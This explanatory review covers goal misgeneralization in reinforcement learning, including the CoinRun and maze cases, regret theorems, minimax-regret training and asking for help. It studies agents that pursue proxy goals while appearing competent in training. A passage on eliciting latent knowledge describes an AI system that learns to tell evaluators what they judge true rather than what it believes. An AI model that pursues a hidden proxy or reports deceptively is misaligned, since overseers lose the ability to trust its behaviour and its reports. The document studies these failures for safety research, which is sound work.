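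Shah and colleagues replicated the failure and found that the original agent scored almost the same whether or not it could see the coin. When they trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level, the agent learned to reach it wherever it was. *CoinRun* (2023) also describes an agent that ran straight past the coin after training on 100,000 levels.

A little variety in training helped less in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse with the cheese always in the upper right corner, and it went to that corner wherever they later put the cheese. They then let the cheese appear within a region around the corner and enlarged the region in steps. Performance improved, but the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

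An agent can learn a proxy goal that doesn't perfectly match the true goal in training. In the Monster Gridworld game, Shah and colleagues gave an agent 1 point for each apple and deducted 1 for each collision with a monster. Shields earned no points but protected the agent, so the best policy was to collect shields while there were monsters and apples once the monsters were gone. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters are almost always present. In 200-step episodes, trained agents often destroyed all the monsters, but the 25-step agent kept collecting shields afterward and got fewer apples than an agent trained on the full 200 steps. Its training contained evidence against the shield goal, because it had received rewards for apples and never for shields. But a policy that overvalued shields could still do well in 25 steps. Training on 100-step episodes solved the problem.

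### Levels that expose a proxy goal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues turn such cases into a general model. The true goal is the reward function that the designer intends, and the proxy goal is another reward function that calls for the same behaviour in most training levels. A policy therefore has two returns in each level, a true return and a proxy return. The model sorts levels by what can happen when a policy pursues the proxy goal perfectly:

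- A level is non-distinguishing if every policy with the highest possible proxy return also has the highest possible true return.
- A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy with the highest possible proxy return falls short of the best true return by more than C.

In the mouse maze, the true goal gives 1 point for reaching the cheese, and the proxy goal gives 1 point for reaching the top-left corner for the first time. Level A, with the cheese in the corner, is non-distinguishing because the best route to the cheese is also the best route to the corner. Level B, with the cheese elsewhere, is distinguishing because a mouse can go straight to the corner, stay there and never get the cheese.

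A mouse in level B could also visit the corner first and then fetch the cheese. This too is optimal for the proxy goal, and it only delays reaching the cheese. The paper's full name for such a level is "possibly proxy C-distinguishing", because the level penalises some ways of pursuing the proxy goal but not necessarily all.

Level U, where walls block the way to the cheese, is non-distinguishing even though the cheese isn't in the corner. Every policy gets a true return of 0 there, so every policy is optimal for the true goal, including all those that go to the corner. But not every policy that is optimal for the true goal is optimal for the proxy. If the mouse can reach the corner in this level, sitting still is optimal for the cheese goal but not for the corner goal. The definitions treat the two goals differently because the distinction depends on whether training in a level can ever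 penalize perfect pursuit of the proxy.

With C = 0, every level belongs to one class or the other. With a larger C, some levels may fall in between, because pursuing the proxy goal there loses some return but never more than C. Discounting also limits which levels can be distinguishing, since a policy can't fall short by more than the best achievable return. With γ = 0.99, a maze can be 0.95-distinguishing only if the cheese is at most six steps away. The numerical examples below ignore discounting, so reachable cheese is always worth 1.

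In this distribution shift, C-distinguishing levels have a total probability of α in training and a larger total probability of β in deployment. All other levels in both distributions are non-distinguishing. The shift is dangerous when α is near 0 and β is near 1. In the original CoinRun experiment, α was 0.

The designer doesn't need to know the proxy goal or which levels are distinguishing. But the model assumes that the reward function is correct in the distinguishing levels, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in unusual cases like these.

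### A near-optimal policy that fails in deployment

Training rarely finds an exact optimum, so the theory considers any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. Theorem 1 of Abdel Sadek and colleagues says that this allows goal misgeneralization if distinguishing levels are rare enough. Suppose that returns under both goals lie between 0 and 1 and that α ≤ ε. Then there is a policy with all of these properties:

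1. Its true return on the training distribution is within ε of the best possible.
2. Its proxy return on the deployment distribution is the best possible.
3. Its true return on the deployment distribution is more than βC below the best possible.

The proof constructs the policy level by level, which works because the policy can observe which level it is in. Each C-distinguishing level has, by definition, a policy that is optimal for the proxy goal and has a regret above C on the true goal, and the constructed policy follows that policy there. In every other level, it follows any policy that is optimal for the proxy goal. The constructed policy is therefore optimal for the proxy goal in every level, and hence under any distribution of levels, which gives property 2.

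For the other two properties, recall that a policy's average regret equals the best average return minus its own. In non-distinguishing levels the constructed policy is also optimal for the true goal, so its regret there is 0. In distinguishing levels its regret is at most 1, because returns lie between 0 and 1. Its average regret in training is therefore

G(π; training) ≤ α · 1 + (1 − α) · 0 = α ≤ ε

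This is property 1. In deployment, its regret exceeds C in every distinguishing level, so

G(π; deployment) > β · C + (1 − β) · 0 = βC

This is property 3, and completes the proof.

Let α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, β = 0.9 and C = 0.95, and let level A be the non-distinguishing level and level B the distinguishing one. The corner-seeker loses at most 0.01 in training, which is within the allowed 0.02. The theorem implies that such a policy loses more than 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 in deployment. The corner-seeker loses 0.9 there, since it gets nothing in level B.

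If the designer accepts any policy within 0.02 of the best training return, the corner-seeker passes, but the imperfect cheese-seeker fails because it misses the cheese 3% of the time.

If α is 0, the theorem applies even with ε = 0, so more training can help only if distinguishing levels sometimes appear.

The condition α ≤ ε is sufficient but not necessary. If the policy's regret in distinguishing levels were 0.6 instead of 1, its loss in training would be 0.6α, which stays within 0.02 until α exceeds about 0.033. So an α slightly above ε does not guarantee safety.

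### How close to optimal training must get

The same calculation shows how much a high average return does guarantee. Write G_D for a policy's average regret on the distinguishing training levels and G_N for its average regret on the rest. If the policy is within ε of the best average return, then

α · G_D + (1 − α) · G_N ≤ ε

Regret is never negative, so we can drop the second term and divide by α:

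G_D ≤ ε/α

With α = 0.01 and ε = 0.02, the bound is 2, which is uninformative because regret can't exceed 1 when returns lie between 0 and 1. To guarantee an average regret of at most 0.02 on the distinguishing levels, training has to get within 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 of the best average return. If distinguishing levels were ten times rarer, it would have to get within 0.00002.

The bound cannot be improved without further assumptions. Suppose the distinguishing levels are a large number of equally likely mazes, and a policy ignores the cheese in 2% of them but acts optimally everywhere else. Its average regret on the distinguishing levels is 0.02 and its total loss in training is 0.0002, exactly the figures above.

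The example also shows why an average over the distinguishing levels can be misleading. The policy fails completely in 2% of these mazes, so it fails most of the time if deployment consists mostly of that 2%. The bound guarantees nothing about the policy's performance in a distinguishing level that never appears in training.

If average regret in training is at most ε, and the shift changes only the share of distinguishing levels and not the relative frequencies within each class, then average regret in deployment is at most (β/α)ε. With α = 0.01 and β = 0.9, the shift can multiply average regret by 90, for example from 0.0002 to 0.018. A bound on worst-case regret doesn't depend on α or β.

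Testing on fresh training levels may not reveal the problem either. If α is 0.00001, there is about a 90% chance that a random sample of 10,000 levels contains no distinguishing level. The corner-seeker would then get a perfect score on the sample.

### Which near-optimal policy training finds

Theorem 1 shows that goal misgeneralization is possible, but not how likely it is. A flawless cheese-seeker also comes within ε of the best training return, and the theorem doesn't imply that training is more likely to produce the corner-seeker. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that they do not model inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training algorithm to arrive at some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well.

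When 2% of CoinRun training levels had randomly placed coins, an agent that ignored the coin would lose at most 2% of the best possible score. Training still produced agents that went for the coin much more often. Either training came within less than 2% of the best possible score, or its inductive bias favoured the coin once there was some evidence for it, and we can't tell which from this result. In two of the grid-worlds that Abdel Sadek and colleagues built, ordinary training needed a share of around 10%, so the 2% figure isn't a general threshold.

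Langosco and colleagues expected agents to learn a proxy when it is easier to learn than the true goal, which might happen because it depends on simpler features or provides feedback more often. In their version of Keys and Chests, an agent earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When keys outnumbered chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. The agent may have learned to value collecting keys because it happens more often than opening chests.

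Another experiment tested which visual features a policy relies on. A simulated mouse learned to find a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the yellow gem 89% of the time, so it generalised by colour more often than by shape, although the training reward didn't favour either choice.

Demonstrations like these don't show how common the problem is. Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their examples to fail, although the agent that followed the wrong bot was a case they found in an existing system. They suggest a more systematic approach, such as varying features that stay fixed in training and measuring how often this leads to goal misgeneralization.

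Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, study inductive bias on a larger scale. Their agents moved through small mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents trained on one goal object each, and another 96 trained on one goal object and then on a second. None of the 108 saw any other object during training, so an agent could do equally well by going for anything red or anything cross-shaped. In the formal model's terms, α was 0 for both proxies.

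The researchers then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They ran 100 episodes for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, some with new colours and shapes. The choices were fairly consistent. When the researchers gave each object a single score per agent, based on three quarters of the pairs, the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. They extended this check to agents that had trained with distractor objects, for a total of 298 agents.

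Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of what happened with the yellow gem, but this depended on the particular features. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black had the least influence of any feature, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.

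Earlier training also affected the result. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds at the end, even though its second goal had neither feature. When the two goals shared a feature, that feature became more important and the agent learned less about the new one. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued crosses much less than one trained only on the red cross. Reversing the order of the goals could change the final preferences considerably, but Brown and Young found no strong order effects when the goals shared no features.

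A simple model predicts an agent's preferences from its sequence of training goals by simulating how the value of each feature changes during training. It has 57 fitted parameters, which all 298 agents share. Its average prediction error was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for assigning equal probability to every outcome. A version that used only the last training goal had an error of 0.204, so earlier goals also helped predict preferences. But a version that ignored the order of the goals did almost as well as the full model, with an error of 0.153. Order mattered in some cases but explained little of the overall variation.

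These agents all used the same network design and training algorithm, with only one random seed per training sequence. Brown and Young attribute the preference for shape to the type of network they used, so other designs may have different biases. The 108 agents without distractors also had no distinguishing levels in training. Their preferences show which proxies training favours without such levels, but not how many it would take to overcome those biases.

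## What a bound on worst-case regret guarantees after a shift

A policy with low average regret in training can have high average regret in deployment, because the shift may put more weight on the levels where it does badly. But if the policy's regret is low in every level, its average regret stays low under any mix of those levels, because the average never exceeds the largest regret in a single level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues base their second theorem on this fact and apply it to policies that come close to the MMER optimum without reaching it.

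### The theorem and its proof

Write M(π) for a policy's worst-case regret, which is the maximum over Λ of G(π; Λ). A policy is ε-approximately MMER if its worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest that any policy achieves:

M(π) ≤ min M(π′) + ε

The minimum is over all policies π′. The definition allows error in the choice of policy but not in the maximum, so it assumes an adversary that always finds the worst distribution for that policy.

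Theorem 2 states that every ε-approximately MMER policy has an expected return within ε of the best possible on the deployment distribution. The theorem assumes that the policy can see the level and that the set the adversary searches contains every deployment level.

The minimum worst-case regret is zero. A policy that sees the level can follow the optimal policy for that level, so its worst-case regret is zero. Regret is never negative, so no policy can do better.

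This step requires a single policy that has zero regret on every distribution. The published proof shows only that each distribution has some policy with zero regret, and that policy could differ from one distribution to another. The combined policy meets the requirement because it has zero regret on all of them.

The rest of the proof takes three steps:

1. The deployment distribution is one of those the adversary could choose, so G(π; deployment) ≤ M(π).
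2. The policy is ε-approximately MMER and the minimum is zero, so M(π) ≤ ε.
3. The policy sees the level, so its regret on a distribution equals the best return there minus its own. Therefore V(π; deployment) ≥ max V(π′; deployment) − ε.

In the mouse example without discounting, the imperfect cheese-seeker has a regret of at most 0.03 in every level. It is therefore 0.03-approximately MMER, and its expected regret is at most 0.03 on any mix of A, B and U. The corner-seeker has a worst-case regret of 1, so it is ε-approximately MMER only if ε is at least 1.

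Theorem 1, which showed that a near-optimal average return permits goal misgeneralization, assumed that returns lie between 0 and 1. Theorem 2 doesn't need this assumption, because its proof never uses an upper limit on regret. But ε is in the same units as the return, so whether 0.03 is a small loss depends on how much reward the designer assigns to success.

### What a small loss can still include

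The proof does not use the proxy goal. It also does not use α, β or C, although all three appear in the paper's statement of the theorem. The theorem therefore limits how much return the policy loses whatever the cause, including when a mouse gets lost. It does not determine which goal the policy pursues.

A policy that loses more than ε of return in any level can't be ε-approximately MMER. But a policy may pursue the proxy goal perfectly and still qualify if it loses little return by doing so. For example, if the cheese is eleven steps away and γ is 0.99, a mouse that makes a two-step detour to visit the corner first loses about 0.018, which is within an ε of 0.03. If γ is 0.95, reaching cheese 70 steps away yields a return of less than 0.03, so a mouse that ignores the cheese can also qualify.

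The bound on return also limits how often the mouse fails. If the best return in a maze is b and the mouse fails to reach the cheese with probability p, its regret is at least p · b. An ε-approximately MMER policy therefore fails with probability at most ε/b. With ε = 0.03 and γ = 0.99, this limit is about 3% for cheese eleven steps away and 5% for cheese 51 steps away. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* shows that, under certain conditions on the rewards, a policy at an exact equilibrium of the minimax-regret game can solve every solvable level.

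A 3% failure rate might be acceptable for a mouse and unacceptable for a surgical robot. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object more generally to measuring performance against the optimum, because such results can't distinguish a policy that helps less than it could from one that does harm. They propose comparing performance with the value the designer would get without deploying any agent. A policy within 0.03 of the best is clearly beneficial if the best policy improves on this baseline by 0.5, but it could leave the designer worse off than deploying no agent if the best possible improvement is only 0.02.

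Falling below the baseline isn't necessarily catastrophic. Marklund and colleagues give the example of a robot that knocks over a vase. To measure severity, they add a second reference point, the value of a simple sequence of states that has no connection to human preferences. This value is typically far below the baseline, because people have spent a long time improving their surroundings. An agent's performance is more catastrophic the further it falls from the baseline towards this value. Theorem 2 can rule out a catastrophic outcome only if the designer knows how far the best return lies above the return from that outcome.

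### When the two objectives have the same solutions

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, so a policy is within ε of the best return on every level distribution if and only if it is ε-approximately MMER (Corollary 3). The "if" direction follows from applying Theorem 2 to each distribution. For the converse, a policy within ε of the best return on every distribution has regret of at most ε on each. Its worst-case regret is therefore at most ε, and because the minimum worst-case regret is zero, the policy is ε-approximately MMER.

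They conclude that MMER, or a refinement of it, is the right objective for a designer who wants to identify all the policies that never misgeneralize. Other training methods may still find some of these policies. The corollary concerns all distributions together, so MMER isn't necessary for coping with one particular shift. For example, a mouse that solves levels A and B but fails in a third has high worst-case regret, but it is optimal if deployment contains only A and B.

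With exact optimisation, the choice of objective often makes no difference. As in the mouse example, if the policy observes the level and the training distribution gives every level some probability, both objectives select exactly the policies with zero regret in every level. If the training distribution leaves out some levels, only MMER requires the policy to be optimal in those levels.

With approximate optimisation, the implication holds in only one direction. Every ε-approximately MMER policy is also within ε of the best average return on any training distribution. But a policy within ε of the best average may do much worse on a rare level, where the only guarantee is the earlier ε/α bound with α replaced by the level's probability.

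For one wall layout and starting position, Abdel Sadek and colleagues evaluated policies with the cheese in each of 122 places. If these 122 levels are equally likely and we ignore discounting, a policy can fail completely in three of them and still have an average regret below 0.03. The average would have to fall to about 0.00025 to guarantee a regret of at most 0.03 in each level. If the walls can also vary freely, a 13-by-13 grid has more than 10⁵⁰ levels, and no realistic training run could bring the average low enough to give a useful guarantee for each one.

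The two theorems use the same ε, but reaching it may not take equal effort under both objectives, because a worst-case regret of 0.03 is a much stricter requirement than an average regret of 0.03. Worst-case regret is also harder to check, because a random sample of levels can give a good estimate of the average and still miss the worst level. The theorems compare policies that meet the same tolerance, so they don't show that a fixed amount of computation produces a safer policy under MMER.

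*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that any agent that satisfies a regret bound for a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates its data. The model is exact if the agent is optimal. A policy that relies on a correlation, such as cheese usually being in the corner, can do well on average without such a model.

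The lowest achievable worst-case regret may also be above zero if no available policy is optimal in every level. In the example from Dennis and colleagues with five levels and six policies, it is 25 for a designer who must pick one policy without randomizing. An approximate solution then guarantees a regret of at most 25 + ε. The minimum may also be above zero if a neural network is too small to represent an optimal policy for every level, or if a policy's observations don't show which level it is in.

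### An adversary that misses the worst level

The definition of approximate MMER assumes a perfect adversary, which no training system has. Abdel Sadek and colleagues relax this assumption in two ways.

One version treats training as a game in which the agent picks a policy and the adversary picks a level distribution at the same time. Suppose the policy's regret on the adversary's distribution Λ is within ε of the lowest possible there, and the adversary has come within δ of the largest regret it could have caused. Since the lowest possible regret on Λ is zero,

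M(π) ≤ G(π; Λ) + δ ≤ ε + δ

The policy is therefore within ε + δ of the best return on any deployment distribution.

In the other version, the adversary sees the policy before it responds. For every policy, it finds a distribution on which that policy's regret is within η of its maximum. The designer then finds a policy whose regret against these responses is within ε of the lowest possible. The lowest possible regret is again zero, because the policy that is optimal in every level has no regret against any response. The bound becomes ε + η by the same reasoning.

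An error in the adversary therefore loosens the bound as much as an equal error in the policy. The bound is reassuring if the adversary nearly always finds the worst levels, but δ can be large. If the adversary never discovers level B and keeps choosing level A, ε is 0 because the corner-seeker is optimal on A. The adversary could have caused a regret of 1 by choosing B, so δ is 1 and the bound allows the policy to fail completely.

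For any policy and adversary, the smallest valid ε and δ add up to the policy's worst-case regret, where ε is the regret on the adversary's levels and δ is the part of the worst-case regret that the adversary has missed. Regret on the adversary's levels would be close to zero whether the policy is robust or the adversary is weak, so a designer who measures only that regret can't tell the two cases apart.

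Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect adversaries to get better at finding or constructing rare levels with high regret as deep learning systems become more capable. This would help only if the adversary improves quickly enough to keep finding the failures of a more capable policy, which their theorems don't address.

### Deployment outside the level space

Theorem 2 covers every distribution over the levels that the designer has specified and nothing else. If the designer specifies single mazes with one piece of cheese, the bound doesn't apply to a maze with two pieces or with a cat. Suppose a share u of deployment levels lies outside the specified set and returns are between 0 and 1. The policy could then lose everything in those levels, so the best general bound on its average regret is

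(1 − u)ε + u

With ε = 0.03 and u = 0.05, this is about 0.08, and most of it comes from the 5% of levels the designer left out.

Supervised learning has a similar limit. In *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, Agarwal and Zhang (2022) assume that the unknown test distribution is the training distribution reweighted by some function from a given family. Such reweighting can make rare examples common, but it can't produce examples that have zero probability in training.

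The designer must specify the right levels, and the system must also be able to train on them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that designers can often train in a very wide range of situations. They cite conventional simulators, generative models that produce interactive environments, and world models, which learn to predict how an environment responds to actions.

A simulated level may still differ from the real one. Suppose every policy's return in simulation is within κ of its return in reality. The best achievable return and the trained policy's return can then each be off by up to κ, so the policy's real regret is at most 2κ above its simulated regret. If κ is 0.05, a worst-case regret of 0.03 in the simulator guarantees only that real regret is at most 0.13. Learned models may be least accurate in unusual situations, where they have little data. Regret-based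 training selects for unusual situations, so its guarantee may depend on the model's least accurate predictions.

### When the reward is wrong

The theorem also assumes that the reward function is correct in the distinguishing levels. Suppose the designer mistakenly rewards reaching the corner instead of the cheese in level B. The corner-seeker's measured regret is then zero in every level, while its true regret in B is still 1. Even a perfect adversary wouldn't help, because it would maximise regret under the wrong reward function.

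Minimax regret can even make such a mistake more harmful. If level B makes up one part in a million of training, a policy that ignores B's reward still gets almost the best average return, so ordinary training may never produce the mistaken behaviour. Under MMER, the wrong reward in B counts as much as the right reward in any other level, so a near-optimal policy has to follow it.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that research on spurious correlations in supervised learning makes the same kind of assumption, since it relies on correct labels for the rare examples that break a correlation. For future work, they suggest treating the true goal as uncertain in rare distinguishing levels, a case their theorems don't cover, and finding ways to encourage safe behaviour despite that uncertainty.

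### When no available level exposes the proxy

Minimax regret gives no protection when every level the designer can use before deployment is non-distinguishing. A policy that perfectly pursues the proxy goal is optimal for the true goal in all of these levels, so its worst-case regret over them is zero and it is an exact MMER policy.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a similar result about honesty. They consider an AI system that answers questions about its environment, including things its developers can't observe. In one example, a system reads weather reports and has to say whether the sun was shining, when nobody has measured sunshine. Developers want the system to report what it believes, but it could instead learn to give the answers its evaluators would judge true. If the evaluators are always right during training, both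 kinds of system get the maximum score.

According to the theorem, no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest system. Friedl and colleagues count the choice of data from the available distributions as part of the strategy, so choosing better training situations doesn't avoid the problem. Like Theorem 1, this result is about what could happen, and they don't claim that training usually produces the dishonest system.

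For cases where the available levels can't expose the proxy, Abdel Sadek and colleagues refer to work on agents that ask for help during deployment. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested this in CoinRun. They trained one agent with the coin always at the right-hand end and another, which served as the expert, with the coin in random places. In 1,000 test levels with randomly placed coins, the first agent chose its own actions except when a rule triggered a request for help, and then the expert chose for it.

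Under five of the rules, the agent asked for help when it seemed unsure which action to take. All five did better than no help, even when requests were rare, and none was significantly better than the others. But most of the requests came at the right-hand wall, after the agent had run past the coin. Two other rules used an anomaly detector on either the game's images or the agent's internal features. These did better, especially the one that used internal features.

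Asking at random significantly outperformed the five rules based on uncertainty and did about as well as the anomaly detectors. Trinh and colleagues suspect this is because random requests also come early in a level, before the agent can miss the coin.

Trinh and colleagues trained two more rules on the test levels themselves, which a designer normally couldn't do, to see how much better a rule could be. Both far outperformed the other rules. The one that used the game's images requested help 11.4% of the time when the coin was in view and never when it wasn't. The one that used only the first agent's internal features requested help less often with the coin present (6.1%) than with it absent (13.4%), and tended to do so near ledges. Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's features don't represent the coin. If so, an agent that has learned to ignore the coin can't use those features to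 detect that the coin has moved.

Some of the same researchers later ran a much larger comparison, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025). They tested 23 methods in 19 environments and trained more than 2,600 policies for deciding whether the agent or the expert should be in control. The agent could also take control back from the expert, which it never encountered during training. To choose among policies without an expert, the researchers simulated the interaction on the training levels, using the fully trained agent as the expert and a less trained copy as the agent.

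This rehearsal worked well, although it requires some knowledge of how badly the agent will do after the shift. No method was consistently best, and all performed well below the best possible policies. Danesh and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the methods being limited to simple kinds of policy.

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), a language model rewarded for asking a human useful questions learned to ask better ones and completed more tasks. Training only on database queries improved its questions in software engineering, and vice versa. This suggests that some of the skill carries over to new kinds of task, but unlike the agents in CoinRun, the model practised asking during training.

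In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that must avoid irreparable mistakes and can consult a mentor. They show that, in general, any algorithm either consults the mentor constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn in the absence of such risks, both the agent's regret and its rate of asking can approach zero over time. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for sequential tasks in which some actions can't be undone, provided the agent can transfer what it learns between similar states.

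In these two papers, as in the bandit problems, regret accumulates while the agent learns, so the results don't bound the regret of a finished policy. The results also assume a mentor who remains available in deployment and knows what to do there, whereas Theorem 2 requires a correct reward in the same situations before deployment.

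## When the policy cannot tell which level it is in

Theorem 2 guarantees a near-optimal return after any shift within the level space, but it assumes that the policy can see which level it is in. In many tasks it can't. For example, an agent in a maze may see only the few squares in front of it. If two levels look the same but require opposite actions, no policy is optimal in both, so even the lowest achievable worst-case regret is above zero.

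### Regret that no policy can avoid

Beukman, Coward and colleagues give an example in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*. An agent stands at the junction of a T-shaped maze. The goal is on the left in level L and on the right in level R, but the agent can't see it. The agent gets a reward of +1 for turning towards the goal and −1 for turning away from it, and the episode then ends.

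Suppose the agent goes left with probability p. Its expected return is 2p − 1 in L and 1 − 2p in R. The best achievable return in each level is 1, because a policy that always goes left is perfect in L and one that always goes right is perfect in R. The regrets are therefore

- 2(1 − p) in L
- 2p in R

The regrets in the two levels always add up to 2. A coin flip (p = 0.5) earns 0 on average and has a regret of 1 in both levels. Any other p raises the regret in one level above 1, so the minimax regret is 1.

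Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend their theory to such cases by restricting the designer to a set of available policies. Here, these are the policies that act the same way whenever their observations are the same. The irreducible regret of a level distribution is the lowest average regret that any available policy achieves on it:

I(Λ) = minimum over available π of G(π; Λ)

The irreducible regret depends on the mix of levels. If L and R are equally likely, every policy has an average regret of 1, so that is the irreducible regret. If L has a probability of 0.9, always going left has an average regret of 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, and no policy does better.

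Not every ambiguity causes irreducible regret. *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) shows that a policy can avoid regret in a given decision exactly when the same action is optimal in essentially all situations that fit its observations. If L and R differed only in the colour of a wall behind the agent, the agent could act optimally without knowing which maze it was in.

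An agent may also be able to find out which level it is in. Suppose a sign two steps behind the junction shows where the goal is. With γ = 0.99, the four-step detour to read it lowers the return by about 0.04, so the irreducible regret of an equal mix of levels falls from 1 to about 0.04.

### What Theorem 3 guarantees

With restricted policies, Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that average regret has an avoidable part and an irreducible part:

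G(π; Λ) = [ max V(π′; Λ) − V(π; Λ) ] + I(Λ)

The maximum is over available policies. The bracketed term is the avoidable part of the regret, the return the policy loses compared with the best available policy for Λ. The formula holds because the policy with the highest return on Λ also has the lowest regret, I(Λ), and any other policy's regret is higher by the return it gives up.

On a mix of 90% L and 10% R, always going left earns 0.8 and a coin flip earns 0. The coin flip has a regret of 1, of which 0.8 is avoidable and 0.2 is unavoidable.

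Theorem 3 uses this decomposition to bound the loss in deployment. Write M* for the minimax regret, the lowest worst-case regret of any available policy. An ε-approximately MMER policy has a regret of at most M* + ε on every distribution, including the deployment distribution. Subtracting the irreducible part leaves

shortfall in deployment ≤ ε + M* − I(deployment)

The difference M* − I(deployment) is the irreducible regret gap. It is zero when the policy observes the level, which gives Theorem 2 again. It is also zero for an equal mix of L and R, where both terms are 1 and a coin flip does as well as any other policy.

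When 90% of levels are L, the gap is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The bound is exact here because the coin flip is the only exact MMER policy, and it averages 0.8 less than always going left. MMER does not account for L being more common, which is the Bayesian objection to Savage's rule. MEV would select the better policy, always going left, if training had the same mix. But if training were 90% L and deployment 90% R, the MEV policy would average −0.8 in deployment, while the coin flip would still average 0.

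### How learning stagnates

The gap can also affect unambiguous levels. Beukman and colleagues add ordinary mazes that pay 0.9 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. The agent can tell these from the T-mazes and could learn to solve them. Ignoring discounting, its regret in an ordinary maze is between 0 and 0.9, while its worst regret in the T-mazes is at least 1.

| Policy | Regret in L | Regret in R | Regret in ordinary mazes | Worst regret |
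|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin in T-mazes, solves ordinary mazes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Flips a coin in T-mazes, fails every ordinary maze | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Always goes left in T-mazes, solves ordinary mazes | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The first two policies are equally good under MMER, although one is far more useful. MMER even ranks the policy that fails every ordinary maze above the one that solves them all but always goes left in a T-maze.

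Training may not find the better of the two tied policies either. Once the agent flips a coin, an adversary that maximises regret chooses L and R equally often and never chooses an ordinary maze. The agent can't lower its regret on this mix, and the adversary can't raise it. Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. Chance and the network's initial weights then mostly determine which of the tied policies training produces.

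If deployment consists only of ordinary mazes, the irreducible regret is 0 and the gap is 1. The best return is 0.9, so Theorem 3 guarantees a return of at least 0.9 − 1 − ε, which is negative. No policy can earn less than 0 in an ordinary maze, so every policy meets this bound. A policy that pursues a proxy goal and never reaches the true goal in an ordinary maze can therefore be an exact MMER policy.

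Raising the reward in the ordinary mazes only slowly increases an MMER policy's guaranteed probability of reaching the goal. If the reward is b, the policy may still have a regret of 1 in these mazes, so it is guaranteed to reach the goal with a probability of at least 1 − 1/b. This is 9% when b is 1.1, and b must be about 33 for a guarantee of 97%.

Ties like this also occur in statistics. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) studies a planner who must choose between treatments when even an unlimited sample might not show which is better. In the class of problems the paper considers, if this ambiguity is large enough relative to sampling error, infinitely many rules minimize worst-case regret, and they can recommend very different choices.

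### Refining the objective in rounds

Beukman and colleagues break the ties with a stricter objective, which they call Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret (BLP). It solves a series of games between an agent and an adversary:

1. Solve the ordinary minimax-regret game, and note every level that the adversary chooses with nonzero probability.
2. Fix the policy's behaviour for every sequence of observations and actions that can occur when it plays those levels.
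3. Remove those levels from the adversary's options, and solve the game again on the rest. The agent can change its behaviour only where step 2 has not fixed it.
4. Repeat until some adversary has chosen every level.

In the example, the first round fixes the agent's policy in the T-mazes as a coin flip. The second adversary can choose only ordinary mazes, so the agent has to learn to solve them. Its regret in those mazes falls from as much as 0.9 to 0.

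The main theorem guarantees that after each round, the policy is still minimax regret over all levels, its regret in the levels that earlier adversaries chose is unchanged, and its worst regret over the remaining levels is no higher than before. The last part holds because the agent can always keep its previous policy. The theorem doesn't guarantee a strict improvement.

Step 2 fixes what the agent does after a given set of observations, so it also affects other levels that look the same. Suppose a third T-maze is indistinguishable from L and R at the junction but gives a reward of only 0.5 for going left and 0 for going right. The agent still chooses left or right with equal probability, so it has a regret of 0.25, which later rounds can't reduce. A BLP policy therefore has the lowest worst-case regret on the remaining levels only among policies that keep the behaviour from earlier rounds.

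Recalculating minimax regret after every observation can undo the original guarantee, as Beukman and colleagues show with a betting example. An agent has to bet $100 on whether it is in level A or level B, after seeing a signal that is correct 99% of the time in both levels. If it follows the signal, it wins $98 on average. The best possible result in either level is $100, so its regret is $2.

Now suppose the agent starts a new minimax-regret calculation after seeing the signal for A. Both levels are still possible, and the calculation assigns them no probabilities. Betting on the wrong level has a regret of 200, so the agent flips a coin to limit its regret to 100. It does the same after the signal for B, so its worst-case regret over the whole game rises from 2 to 100. BLP avoids this problem because it changes behaviour only after observations that could not have occurred in earlier rounds.

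A second theorem explains the word "Bayesian" in the name. After any sequence of observations that can occur under a BLP policy, the policy acts optimally for some beliefs about which level it is in, and it updates these beliefs by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. The beliefs come from the adversaries' choices rather than from how often levels actually occur. For example, the coin flip is optimal for someone who thinks L and R are equally likely.

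Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that this kind of refinement can address the irreducible regret gap. In the example, it solves the problem for ordinary mazes, where a BLP policy earns the full 0.9. But it leaves the shortfall of 0.8 unchanged when deployment is 90% L, because every BLP policy is also an MMER policy and so still flips a coin.

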